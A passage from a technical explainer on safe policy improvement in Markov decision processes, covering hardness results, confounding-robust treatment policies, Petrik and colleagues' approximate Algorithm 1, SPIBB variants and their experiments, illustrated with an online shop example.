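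The assumption is stronger than the proof needs. Errors in states the baseline never reaches don't matter, and the shop doesn't have to know which of two states an email leads to, as long as the baseline earns the same from both. But counting alone never brings the shop's error bound to zero.

If the baseline's return varies little, the problem can be solved almost optimally. Let W be the baseline's best-case return minus its worst-case return. The separate-bounds test detects every guaranteed improvement larger than W, so when the accept-or-reject algorithm keeps the baseline, it falls short of the best guarantee by at most W.

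The same limit holds when the algorithm accepts π₀. Let v be the worst-case return of π₀, which is the highest worst-case return of any policy. In its worst-case model, π_S earns at most v and the baseline earns at least its own worst-case return, so the best guaranteed improvement is at most v minus the baseline's worst-case return. The algorithm guarantees an improvement of at least v minus the baseline's best-case return, which is W below that upper bound.

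The shop can compute W in advance by solving two linear programs, and if W is small, the hardness results matter little to it. The bound can't be lower in general, because in the ±M example the algorithm rejects a guaranteed gain of up to 2M, and W equals 2M there.

Petrik and colleagues leave open which other kinds of uncertainty set make the problem tractable.

### Few shared uncertain choices

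If two given policies share no uncertain choice, their worst-case difference under independent uncertainty can be computed with two linear programs, one for the new policy's worst-case return and one for the baseline's best-case return. Engelen and colleagues count a choice as shared only if both policies can reach the state and both may take the action there.

The shop can use the same idea to find a policy as well as check one, by forbidding every uncertain action that the baseline uses and maximizing worst-case return with the remaining actions. The resulting policy has the largest guaranteed improvement of any policy that obeys the ban. But the ban would stop the shop from emailing dissatisfied customers even where emailing works, so the resulting policy may well be worse than the baseline.

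The problem is still manageable with a few shared choices if none of them lies on a cycle, because the worst case is then at an extreme point of the uncertainty set. The shop can fix each shared choice at one of its extremes. Each remaining uncertain choice then affects only one policy, so the problem again splits into one part for each policy. Ten shared choices with two extremes each give 1,024 combinations, and each combination takes two linear programs. Forty give about 10¹² combinations. The time grows exponentially with the number of shared choices but not with the number of states.

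### Decisions with no later consequences

Suppose the process ends after a single action. Let p(s) be the share of customers who start in state s, and let q_ξ(s,a) be the expected return of taking action a there under model ξ. Then

ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) = Σ over s of p(s) · Σ over a of [ π(a|s) − π_B(a|s) ] · q_ξ(s,a).

The difference is linear in nature's probabilities when the policy is fixed, and in the shop's probabilities when the model is fixed. If linear inequalities describe Ξ and the shop may randomize, a linear program can solve such a game in polynomial time, even if the uncertainty is coupled. In a longer process, the return contains products of the uncertain probabilities along each path, so the difference is no longer linear in them.

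With only two actions, to treat or not to treat, the formula becomes simpler still. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* writes the gain for one person as

[ π(X) − π_B(X) ] · [ Y(1) − Y(0) ],

where X is what the records show about the person and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment. Only people whose treatment changes contribute to the difference, and the only unknown is the effect of treatment on them.

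In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) minimize worst-case regret against a baseline in medical decisions of this kind. The uncertainty comes from hidden confounding, which arises when doctors choose treatments using information that the records don't contain. A drug that doctors give mainly to sicker patients looks less effective than it is. More records of the same kind don't remove this error.

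The standard way to estimate a new policy's results from old records is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If patients with certain recorded characteristics get a drug 25% of the time, each one who got it counts as four patients. A particular patient's true probability may have been higher or lower because of information that wasn't recorded. Kallus and Zhou assume that the true odds differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor Γ. With Γ = 1.5, the true probability lies between 18% and 33%, and the weight lies between 3 and 5.5. The robust regret is the largest regret against the baseline that any weights within these limits can produce.

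The outcome Y is a loss, so lower values are better and positive regret means harm. For patient i, who received treatment T, let

r_i = [ π(T|X) − π_B(T|X) ] · Y.

The estimated regret is the sum of the weighted averages of r_i within each treatment group. Nature's weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each average, but rescaling them turns the problem into a linear program. Kallus and Zhou also prove that the problem can be solved by sorting the patients in each group by r_i, because Nature gives the lowest possible weight to every patient whose r_i is below some cut-off and the highest possible weight to everyone else. A group of n patients has at most n + 1 such cut-offs to check, compared with 2ⁿ combinations of extreme weights.

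For example, suppose four treated patients have r = −2, −1, 0 and 3, and each weight can range from 3 to 5.5. With equal weights, the weighted average of r is 0. If only the last patient's weight is raised from 3 to 5.5, the average rises to 7.5/14.5, or about 0.52. If the third patient's weight is raised too, the average falls to about 0.44. The worst case is therefore about 0.52.

Choosing the policy can still be difficult, because doctors usually want a simple rule. For rules based on a weighted score of the patient's characteristics, Kallus and Zhou improve the policy in small steps from several starting points, which may miss the best one. For decision trees, they use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Whatever policy results, with high probability its true regret exceeds the computed worst case by at most a term proportional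 to 1/√n, provided that Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding.

### Tests on medical and court data

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a randomized trial. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, hormones raised the rate of heart disease, and the investigators stopped the treatment arm early. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy tended to lead healthier lives.

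Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody. The loss was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial benefit for treated women that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

With a benefit of 0.93, the robust policy did better than the baseline for some values of Γ, while two methods that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. With small benefits, the robust method avoided the harm the other methods caused, but it had little or nothing to gain. With benefits above about 1, treating most women was right, and one of the methods that ignored hidden confounding did better than the robust method. The confounding in this test was real, but the benefit was artificial, so the results aren't evidence about who should take hormones.

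The user has to choose Γ. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. Apart from variables such as age, this gave values up to about 1.2. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 had no estimated worst-case harm for confounding up to 1.2, while one trained with Γ = 1.05 could do much worse than the baseline at 1.1 to 1.2. The guarantee therefore depends on the user's judgment of how important the unrecorded information is. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops a more efficient estimator for the same kind of problem, which outperformed Kallus and Zhou's in simulations as confounding grew.

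Uncertainty can also arise because the existing rule is deterministic, always giving the same action to the same kind of person. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. The data show how well the rule works but contain no examples of the same kind of person receiving a different action. Since the baseline's value is a known constant, minimizing worst-case regret against it is the same as maximizing worst-case value, as in Proposition 7.

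Learning about the alternatives requires an assumption, and Ben-Michael and colleagues usually assume that average outcomes change only gradually from one group to the next. In one of their numerical examples, an action would help people at every level of some scale, but the baseline takes it only for those at level 10 or above. The safe policy extends the action down to level 4, which raises welfare by 2.5%. Extending it to every level would raise welfare by 4.2%, but levels below 4 are too far from the data to guarantee a gain.

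One study applied the method to a risk assessment tool that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people before trial. The tool flags anyone with at least 4 points as at elevated risk of a new violent crime. The data covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the tool's output in 948 of them. When the assumed penalty for a new violent crime was low enough, the safe policy flagged fewer people. In one analysis, it flagged only those with at least 6 points. When the penalty was high, it kept the existing rule. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the tool's overall recommendation, which is either cash bail or release on a signature.

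These results used 80% confidence, lower than the shop's 95%. They also relied on a rule of thumb that limited how quickly the effects could change between groups to three times the largest change between neighboring estimates. If the true changes are larger, the guarantee doesn't hold.

### A finite list of models

With a short list of candidate models, checking a given policy is easy. Choosing the best policy is also easy if the process ends after one action, because each model adds a single linear constraint. For longer processes, choosing the best policy is NP-hard, even when the baseline earns 0 in every model.

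A reduction from 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals in each clause, shows this. Take the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

Each variable becomes a state in which the shop chooses between true and false, and each clause becomes a model. In the first model, the process visits x₁, x₂ and x₃ until the shop's choice makes a literal of the first clause true, and then pays 1. If no choice does so, it pays 0. The second model treats the second clause in the same way. The baseline refuses to start and earns 0. (Discounting is left out, but waiting states could make all the paths equally long.)

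The shop has to choose one policy before it knows which model is true. If it makes x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false, it earns 1 in both models. In general, some policy guarantees an improvement of 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, even if policies can randomize. If a formula with m clauses is unsatisfiable, every set of choices makes at least one clause false, so the clauses' probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Some clause is then false with probability at least 1/m, and the guaranteed improvement is at most 1 − 1/m.

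The baseline's return is a constant here, so by Proposition 7 the problem becomes a robust MDP. But the list of models couples the transitions in different states, which makes this robust MDP itself hard to solve. The hardness reduction needs as many models as there are clauses, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard with only two or three models.

### Exact search and sampling

A mixed-integer program can find the best deterministic policy for a finite list of models. It has a yes-or-no variable x(s,a) for each state-action pair, which is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. For each model ξ, it also has a variable y_ξ(s,a) for the expected discounted number of times that the policy does so. The program is to

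maximize t, subject to t ≤ Σ over s and a of r(s,a) · y_ξ(s,a) − ρ(π_B, ξ) for every model ξ.

Further constraints make the visits in each model consistent with its transition probabilities, allow only one action per state, and force y_ξ(s,a) to be 0 wherever x(s,a) is 0. The shop calculates the baseline's returns beforehand, so they are constants. Replacing them with the best achievable return in each model would give regret against the best policy, the objective that Ahmed and colleagues use with sampled models.

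With 100 models, the online shop's program has 40 yes-or-no variables and 4,000 continuous ones. Solvers can often handle problems of this size, although the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

If the list is only a sample from a larger uncertainty set, the solution may not be safe, because the worst model may be missing from the sample. The value t is then an upper limit on what deterministic policies can guarantee over the full set. The shop can search for the worst model for the policy just found, add it to the list and solve again. Each search gives a lower limit, and the shop can stop once the two limits are close enough. But each search requires the same policy comparison that is hard in general.

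Engelen and colleagues tested sampling on problems with between 98 and 1,813 states, though they minimized regret against the best policy and used a heuristic instead of an exact method. Even the smallest problem has 7⁹⁵ deterministic policies, or about 10⁸⁰, so trying them all is impossible. Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes on a laptop.

Coupling makes these problems easier to sample because only two unknown numbers, such as wind strength and the chance of a dropped command, determine all the uncertain transitions. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 100 regions that cover every possible model. Six unknown numbers would give a million regions, and under independent uncertainty every uncertain transition adds at least one unknown.

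### What NP-hardness implies after October 2026

The hardness proofs show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Until recently, they also supported the stronger conclusion that the time needed to minimize regret grows exponentially with the number of states. That conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and on the corrected 2016 construction, in which the number of states is proportional to the length of the formula.

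In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, gives the running time of its 3-SAT algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, so a reduction from SAT is no longer a reason to expect exponential running times. It still grows faster than any polynomial, and only a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP.

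The new algorithm may not be faster for formulas of practical size. The previous record, listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, was about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, this is about 4 × 10¹¹, while exp(n/√log n), taken literally, is about 2 × 10²⁰. The new formula is smaller only above about 1.1 million variables, where both exceed 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Nor does a faster SAT algorithm automatically speed up regret minimization, because the reductions turn formulas into regret problems, not regret problems into formulas.

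A translation in the useful direction exists in one case, when no shared uncertain choice lies on a cycle. Policy comparison under independent uncertainty is then in coNP, so a polynomial-time procedure can turn it into a question about whether a formula is satisfiable. The formula has to encode all the arithmetic for computing both returns, so it may have far more variables than the original problem has uncertain choices. If 50 two-way choices became 2,500 variables, trying all 2⁵⁰ combinations directly would be much faster than running the new algorithm on the formula.

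### Approximate answers

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that under general coupled uncertainty, even approximating a single policy's worst-case return is NP-hard. Approximating its guaranteed improvement over a baseline is therefore NP-hard too, because the two quantities are equal when the baseline always earns 0.

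Kumar and colleagues argue that this proof doesn't apply if the only constraint is a limit on the total error across all state-action pairs, because the proof needs many separate constraints. They conclude that such problems may be tractable. However, their method evaluates one policy at a time rather than the difference between two, and the problems could still be hard even if this proof doesn't apply.

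Under independent uncertainty, the construction by Engelen and colleagues rules out some approximations of policy comparison. In the version where the consistency policy checks every variable in turn, the regret is 2 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1 for an unsatisfiable one. If the new policy also receives a fixed reward of 2, its guaranteed improvement is 0 for a satisfiable formula and at least 1 for an unsatisfiable one. An algorithm that always found at least 1% of the true guaranteed improvement, without ever overstating it, would return 0 for satisfiable formulas and a positive number for unsatisfiable ones, so it would decide SAT. An algorithm whose error was always below 1/2 would also decide SAT.

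Choosing a policy for a list of models has a similar limit. In the reduction from 3-SAT, a shop that tosses a fair coin for every variable satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it guarantees 7/8 without looking at the formula. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses. For formulas of the second kind, no policy guarantees noticeably more than 7/8. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come much closer to the best guarantee than tossing coins does.

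Neither argument covers the shop's problem of choosing a policy against a fixed baseline under independent uncertainty. The accept-or-reject algorithm comes within W of the best guaranteed improvement. Neither Petrik and colleagues nor Engelen and colleagues tighten that bound or prove that a tighter one is impossible.

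## The approximate algorithm that treats the baseline's transitions as known

Petrik and colleagues also propose an approximation, Algorithm 1, that can change the baseline in some states and keep it in others, unlike the accept-or-reject algorithm. Algorithm 1 assumes that the transitions of the baseline's actions are known exactly. By Proposition 7, this assumption makes the problem easy.

### The steps

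The algorithm takes the estimate P̂, a deterministic baseline π_B and the error function e. The first three of its five lines go through every state s and action a and define a new error function:

ẽ(s,a) = 0 if a = π_B(s), and ẽ(s,a) = e(s,a) otherwise.

The fourth line solves the original problem with the smaller uncertainty set Ξ(P̂, ẽ) that these errors define:

maximize over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ(P̂, ẽ) of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

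The fifth line returns the resulting policy. For the online shop, ten of the 40 errors become zero and the other 30 don't change.

The term ρ(π_B, ξ) is now constant and could go, as a NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues pointed out, which leaves a standard robust MDP. If b is the baseline's action in state s, the value v(s) is the larger of

r(s,b) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,b) v(s')

and

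max over a ≠ b of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over ξ(·|s,a) of Σ ξ(s'|s,a) v(s') ].

So the algorithm values the baseline's action at its estimate and every other action at its worst case.

### Falling back on the baseline

Suppose the shop makes one decision about a customer, and keeping the customer is worth 1. The baseline's action keeps the customer with an estimated probability of 0.5, which the algorithm treats as exact. An alternative action has an estimated probability of 0.7.

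| How far the alternative's probability may be off | Its worst case | Value of the baseline's action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Keep the baseline |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Switch |

The algorithm switches once the possible error in the alternative's probability falls below 0.2, which means an L1 error below 0.4. With the shop's error formula, that takes about 170 observations of the alternative. If the alternative is phoning, the shop has only a dozen calls, so phoning's worst case is still 0.

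The algorithm makes this comparison in every state. The shop might offer discounts to inactive customers, for whom it has plenty of data on discounts, but keep emailing dissatisfied ones.

Another reviewer asked why Algorithm 1 should be better than maximizing worst-case return over the original uncertainty set without any test, since neither method comes with a guarantee. One answer is that the plain robust method can leave the baseline for a worse action whose outcome is less uncertain. If the baseline's success probability is estimated at 0.5 but may be off by 0.1, its worst case is 0.4, so the plain method would switch to an alternative known to succeed with probability 0.45. Algorithm 1 would keep the baseline because it compares 0.45 with the estimate of 0.5. In a single decision, whenever Algorithm 1 leaves the baseline, the plain method does too, because the baseline's worst case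 is never higher than its estimate.

The gain that the algorithm computes is at least as large as the best guaranteed improvement over Ξ, because every model in the smaller set also belongs to Ξ. If the computed gain is zero, no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement, and keeping the baseline is an exact solution. A positive computed gain does not prove that a policy with a positive guaranteed improvement exists.

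### How the safety guarantee is lost

The safety argument for π_S requires the true model P* to be in the uncertainty set. P* is almost never in the smaller set, because an estimate from data almost never matches the true probabilities exactly.

Suppose the baseline's action has an estimated success probability of 0.5, which may be off by up to 0.4, and its true probability is 0.9. An alternative is known to succeed with probability 0.6. Algorithm 1 compares 0.6 with 0.5 and switches, which loses 0.3. Under the exact objective, the worst case for switching is a baseline probability of 0.9, so switching has a guaranteed improvement of −0.3. Switching for only some customers also has a negative guaranteed improvement, so the exact solution is to keep the baseline.

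For decisions without later consequences, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* derives the exact rule for choosing between two actions. The rule keeps the baseline whenever the range of possible effects of switching includes zero. Here the range is from 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the rule keeps the baseline. Algorithm 1 in effect replaces this range with the single number 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The two methods agree when the baseline's probability is known, as in the table above.

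Sampling alone is unlikely to produce an error as large as 0.4 unless there are very few observations. If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of two or fewer successes in four tries is about 5%, but the chance of five or fewer in ten is only about 0.2%. A large error could also arise because customers have changed since the shop collected its data. Smaller errors are much more common, and they matter whenever the alternative is only slightly better than the baseline's estimate.

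A third reviewer asked whether Algorithm 1 can be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution, and it can. If the baseline's action has an estimated success probability of 0 but actually always succeeds, the algorithm switches to an alternative known to succeed 1% of the time and loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand.

### States that the baseline rarely visits

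Even when the shop knows the baseline's return very well, the algorithm can go wrong by sending customers into unfamiliar states.

Suppose the shop knows from thousands of records that emailing dissatisfied customers keeps exactly half of them. A short trial has established that a discount always moves such a customer into a very active state that customers otherwise seldom reach. The baseline also sends an email in that state, but the shop has only ten records of this. Eight of those customers stayed, but the error bound is so wide that the true probability of staying could be almost anything.

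Algorithm 1 sets that error to zero because the email is a baseline action. It values the very active state at 0.8, which is higher than 0.5, so it offers everyone the discount. If the true probability in the very active state is 0.3, the shop keeps 30% of its dissatisfied customers instead of 50%. The plain robust method would have kept the baseline because the very active state has a worst-case value of zero.

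The poor estimate did no harm before, because the baseline rarely brought customers into that state. The optimizer also tends to favor states whose success rates are overestimated by chance, because it maximizes value and takes the estimates as exact. If a larger shop has 20 rarely visited states, each with ten records and a true success rate of 50%, the chance that at least one of them shows eight or more successes is about two in three. If the shop has no records for a baseline action in some state, the algorithm treats whatever placeholder the shop put in P̂ as certain.

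### The two justifications

Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for assuming no error in the baseline's transitions. The first is that the baseline has usually produced the data, so there may be enough to estimate its transitions well. This is reasonable for states that the baseline visits often. One reviewer accepted the approximation for this reason when the data come mostly from the baseline, with occasional exploration of other actions. But the example of the very active customers shows that a large dataset from the baseline can still contain little data about its action in some states.

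The reason also fails if a policy other than the baseline produced the data. In one of the paper's experiments, on a grid with 36 states and four actions, a policy that chose actions uniformly at random gathered the samples. With 3,000 samples, each state-action pair has about 21 on average. For a pair with that many samples, the error formula at δ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1.8, out of a possible 2. The algorithm replaces this bound with zero for every baseline action.

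The second reason is that errors in transition probabilities often affect both policies similarly, so they barely change the difference between the policies' returns. The same reviewer found this unclear. The paper supports it with the ±10 example, where both policies always take the same uncertain action in the second state. If the two outcomes are about equally likely under P̂, Algorithm 1 values the second state at about 0 for both policies, computes a gain of 1, and correctly switches.

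But in the variant where the baseline reaches that state only eight times out of ten, the algorithm would still compute a gain of about 1, although the guaranteed improvement is −1. The argument also doesn't justify ignoring the baseline's error in a state where the new policy takes a different action. There, the error affects only the baseline's return, as in the example with true probability 0.9.

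According to Engelen and colleagues, comparing two policies under independent uncertainty is hard because of the uncertain choices that both policies share. With a deterministic baseline, every shared choice is a baseline action, so Algorithm 1 removes all the shared uncertainty, which explains why it is fast. It also removes the uncertainty about actions that only the baseline takes, even though that uncertainty would not have made the comparison hard.

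In the paper's other experiment, on buying and selling energy with a battery, the only uncertainty is how the energy price will move, and Petrik and colleagues state that this doesn't depend on the policy. But Algorithm 1, taken literally, treats the price as predictable if the operator follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise. A reviewer doubted that assuming known baseline transitions was realistic there, and wondered whether the operator's actions might control the price.

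Treating the baseline's transitions as known can make the algorithm too cautious. Suppose the baseline earns 10 if the price rises and 0 if it doesn't, while another action earns 1 more in either case. The estimated chance of a rise is 0.5 and may be off by 0.2. The algorithm uses the estimate for the baseline, which it values at 5, and the worst case for the other action, which it values at 0.3 · 11 + 0.7 · 1 = 4, so it passes up a certain gain of 1. Optimizing the exact objective would find this gain only with coupled uncertainty, where the chance of a rise must be the same for both actions.

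### A bound on the damage

The reviewers' main complaint was that the paper gave no guarantee for Algorithm 1. For this reason, one doubted that the work would have much practical impact, and another asked whether the paper could bound the error when the assumption doesn't hold. The published reviews mention an author response but don't include it. The July 2016 preprint by Petrik and colleagues lists approximate algorithms with tighter guarantees as future work, and the final paper contains no bound for Algorithm 1.

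The limit on how much a policy's return can change between two models, from the proof of Theorem 5, is enough to derive one. Let π̃ be the policy that Algorithm 1 returns and G the gain that it computes. Take the true model and replace the transitions of all baseline actions with their estimates. The resulting model belongs to the smaller set, so in it π̃ earns at least G more than the baseline. Putting the true transitions back changes both returns. Each distribution moves by at most e(s,a), half the distance allowed in that proof, so applying the limit to each return gives

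ρ(π̃, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ G − γR_max/(1 − γ)² · [ ē_B(π̃) + ē(π_B) ].

Here ē(π_B) is the baseline's average error, as before, and ē_B(π̃) is the average error of the baseline actions that π̃ still takes, weighted by how much time π̃ spends in each state and counting zero wherever it takes another action. The first term accounts for the risk that the baseline's return is higher than its estimate, and the second for the risk that the new policy relies on baseline actions in states with little data.

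The bound requires a lot of data to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 90, while the largest possible loss is 20. If every baseline action has the same error, the shop needs about 2,200 samples of each action before the bound falls below 20. The shop also can't calculate the averages exactly, because they depend on the true model.

The shop could instead check π̃ after computing it. The separate-bounds test over the original set would restore safety, but no policy passes that test unless π₀ does, so Algorithm 1's policy would never pass when π₀ fails. A direct check of the worst-case difference is less strict, and it is feasible when π̃ and the baseline share few uncertain choices and none lies on a cycle.

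### No hedging

A robust MDP with independent uncertainty always has a deterministic optimal policy, so Algorithm 1 can always return a deterministic policy, even when only a randomized policy can guarantee an improvement.

In the new country, the even mixture of emailing and discounts guarantees a gain of 1/2. Suppose the estimate is that 60% of customers there reply to emails. Algorithm 1 treats this estimate as exact because the baseline sends emails. It computes a value of 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 1 = 2.2 for emailing customers and then phoning those who reply, compared with 2 for the discount and 1.6 for the baseline. It therefore sends everyone an email and computes a gain of 0.6, but the actual gain is 0 if nobody replies. With an estimate of 40%, it would select the discount for everyone, which gains nothing if all customers reply.

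### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from the same uncertainty set and the same comparison with a baseline, but falls back on the baseline differently. Its method, SPIBB, counts how many times each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count N(s,a) is below a threshold N_∧, the new policy must take action a in state s with the same probability as the baseline. Subject to this rule, SPIBB maximizes the return under P̂.

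They illustrate one update step with four actions in a single state:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

SPIBB leaves the probabilities of actions 1 and 4 unchanged and moves the rest to action 3, the better of the two well-observed actions. Action 4 looks best, but SPIBB doesn't increase its probability because its high estimate may be due to luck. The variant is also allowed to take a rarely observed action less often than the baseline does, so it drops action 1, but it has no safety guarantee.

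When a baseline action's transitions are poorly known, Algorithm 1 treats their estimate as exact and compares other actions with it, while SPIBB keeps taking the baseline action whatever its estimated value. In the example where the baseline's true probability is 0.9 and its estimate is 0.5, SPIBB would keep the baseline if it had too few observations of that action. With enough observations, SPIBB would compare the estimates, but an error of 0.4 would then be very unlikely.

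SPIBB still uses the estimates of rarely observed actions to calculate the value of reaching a state. The proof by Laroche and colleagues avoids the problem with the very active customers by requiring that the baseline generated the data. It treats a well-observed action, together with all the copied baseline actions that follow it, as one long step. If the baseline itself sometimes offered discounts and then carried on as usual, the records would directly show what happened to customers after a discount. A thousand discounts that all led to the very active state would come with a thousand records of what happened next. The shop's short trial recorded only the first step, so the guarantee wouldn't apply, and SPIBB could make the same mistake as Algorithm 1.

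With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π earns at least ρ(π_B, P*) − ζ, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N_∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_B, P̂) ]

and V_max is an upper bound on the absolute value of any return. The first term is the allowance for error, and the part in brackets is the estimated improvement. If the estimated improvement is larger than the allowance, ζ is negative and the policy is certain, at that confidence level, to be better than the baseline.

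SPIBB's allowance depends on the user's threshold, N_∧, not on the least-observed pair in the data. A shop can make the allowance as small as it likes by raising N_∧, but SPIBB then copies the baseline almost everywhere. Algorithm 1 has no setting that limits the damage from errors in the baseline's transitions.

In practice, users choose thresholds far too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. One test problem from Laroche and colleagues has 25 states, four actions, returns between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95. With N_∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 128. Bringing it below 1, the full range of returns, would take a threshold of about 330,000. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SPIBB as a practical alternative to methods that need a lot of data on every state-action pair. That description is fair, but at practical thresholds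 SPIBB's safety has to be judged by experiment.

### When each method can change anything

One of the three reasons Laroche and colleagues left Algorithm 1 out of their experiments was that their baselines sometimes took every action in every state. If all of those count as baseline actions, Algorithm 1 sets every error to zero and optimizes for P̂ with no protection. This is a serious limitation, though Petrik and colleagues define the algorithm only for deterministic baselines.

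Another reason was that the algorithm would need a conservative safety test, which always failed in their experiments. They also said the algorithm was too slow to test thoroughly, but this is less convincing because Algorithm 1 solves one robust MDP, and so does a method they included in their experiments.

SPIBB has the opposite limitation. If a deterministic baseline produced all the data, every other action has a count of zero, so SPIBB must return the baseline unchanged. Algorithm 1 works with error bounds and not directly with counts, so it can still use an untried action if the shop knows something about it from another source, such as a physical model or a rule that excludes certain transitions.

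Both methods need to know what the baseline does. When people made the past decisions, as in medicine, there may be no written policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from how often each action appears in each state, and prove that SPIBB's guarantee still holds with a larger allowance for error. For a problem of the shop's size, with γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and 10,000 recorded customer histories, the allowance grows by about 1.6, where the largest possible loss is 20. Estimating the baseline also lowers the confidence level, in this case by 10 percentage points.

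A fixed threshold treats 19 observations and none as the same if N_∧ is 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a limit on how far the policy may move from the baseline in each state:

Σ over a of e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2, the error for emails is 0.1 and the error for calls is 1.5. Phoning a share x of the customers who now get an email uses (0.1 + 1.5) · x of the limit, so the shop may phone at most 12.5% of them. If more data reduced the error for calls to 0.3, it could phone half. The error of the baseline's own action counts toward this limit, whereas Algorithm 1 ignores it. The extra freedom weakens the guarantee. As Simão and colleagues note, for a given V_max the bound on the possible loss grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), while SPIBB's bound grows only in proportion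 to 1/(1 − γ).

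## How the approximation performed in experiments

Algorithm 1 has no safety guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Petrik and colleagues ran two in 2016, one on a grid that models a website's customers and one on trading energy with a battery.

### The customer grid

The grid has 12 columns for the stages of a customer's dealings with the website and three rows for traits such as overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column and ranges from −3 to 5. A move left or right fails with probability 90%, 20% or 30%, depending on the row, and a failed move puts the customer in a random column. A move up or down always puts the customer in a random column. Customers start in the row with the 90% failure rate. The baseline is the policy that would be optimal if rows didn't matter, so it never deliberately moves customers out of that row.

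Petrik and colleagues compared four methods on up to 3,000 recorded transitions: optimizing for the estimated model P̂ (the "plain model"), the reward-adjusted method, the accept-or-reject algorithm and Algorithm 1. They report the results only as curves averaged over 40 runs. The plotted scale runs from −20% to 40% improvement over the baseline and includes the optimal policy, so no method could improve on the baseline by more than about 40%. With few samples, Algorithm 1 did significantly better than the other three methods, while the plain model could do significantly worse than the baseline. They describe the reward-adjusted method as sometimes "extremely conservative".

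The paper also concludes that Algorithm 1 reliably finds safe policies. An average over 40 runs can't establish that, because gains in most runs can outweigh losses in a few, and the paper reports neither the spread nor the worst run.

The size of the gains is also hard to reconcile with the paper's error formula. With 36 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 2 for any state-action pair with 16 or fewer samples. At a bound of 2, nature can send the customer to the worst state with certainty. Rewards in the grid don't depend on the action, so Algorithm 1 then has no basis for choosing another action over the baseline's. The dataset must exceed about 2,400 transitions before the average pair has more than 16 samples, and raising δ to 0.5 lowers this only to about 2,200. Algorithm 1 should therefore have returned the baseline over most of the plotted range, except in a few states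 with far more data than average.

The reported gains suggest that the experiments used much smaller error bounds than the formula gives. The paper doesn't report the δ used or the resulting errors. Smaller bounds may well be sensible in practice, but the formula's guarantee wouldn't cover them.

A uniformly random policy collected the samples for the grid experiment, so the baseline's actions had no more data than any others. Good results in this setting are encouraging, but they don't show how Algorithm 1 performs on the data an organization would normally have, which come mostly from the baseline.

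### Trading energy with a battery

In the second experiment, an operator buys energy, stores it in a battery and sells it later. The state consists of the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price level. The reward is the money earned or spent, minus a cost for battery wear. The battery's physics is known, so the only uncertainty is how the price moves among ten levels.

The baseline is the optimal policy for a simplified problem that merges the ten price levels into three. This description comes from the July 2016 preprint by Petrik and colleagues, since the final paper doesn't describe the baseline. The preprint also shows that low prices appear in the data more often than high ones, so what follows a high price is more uncertain in the model.

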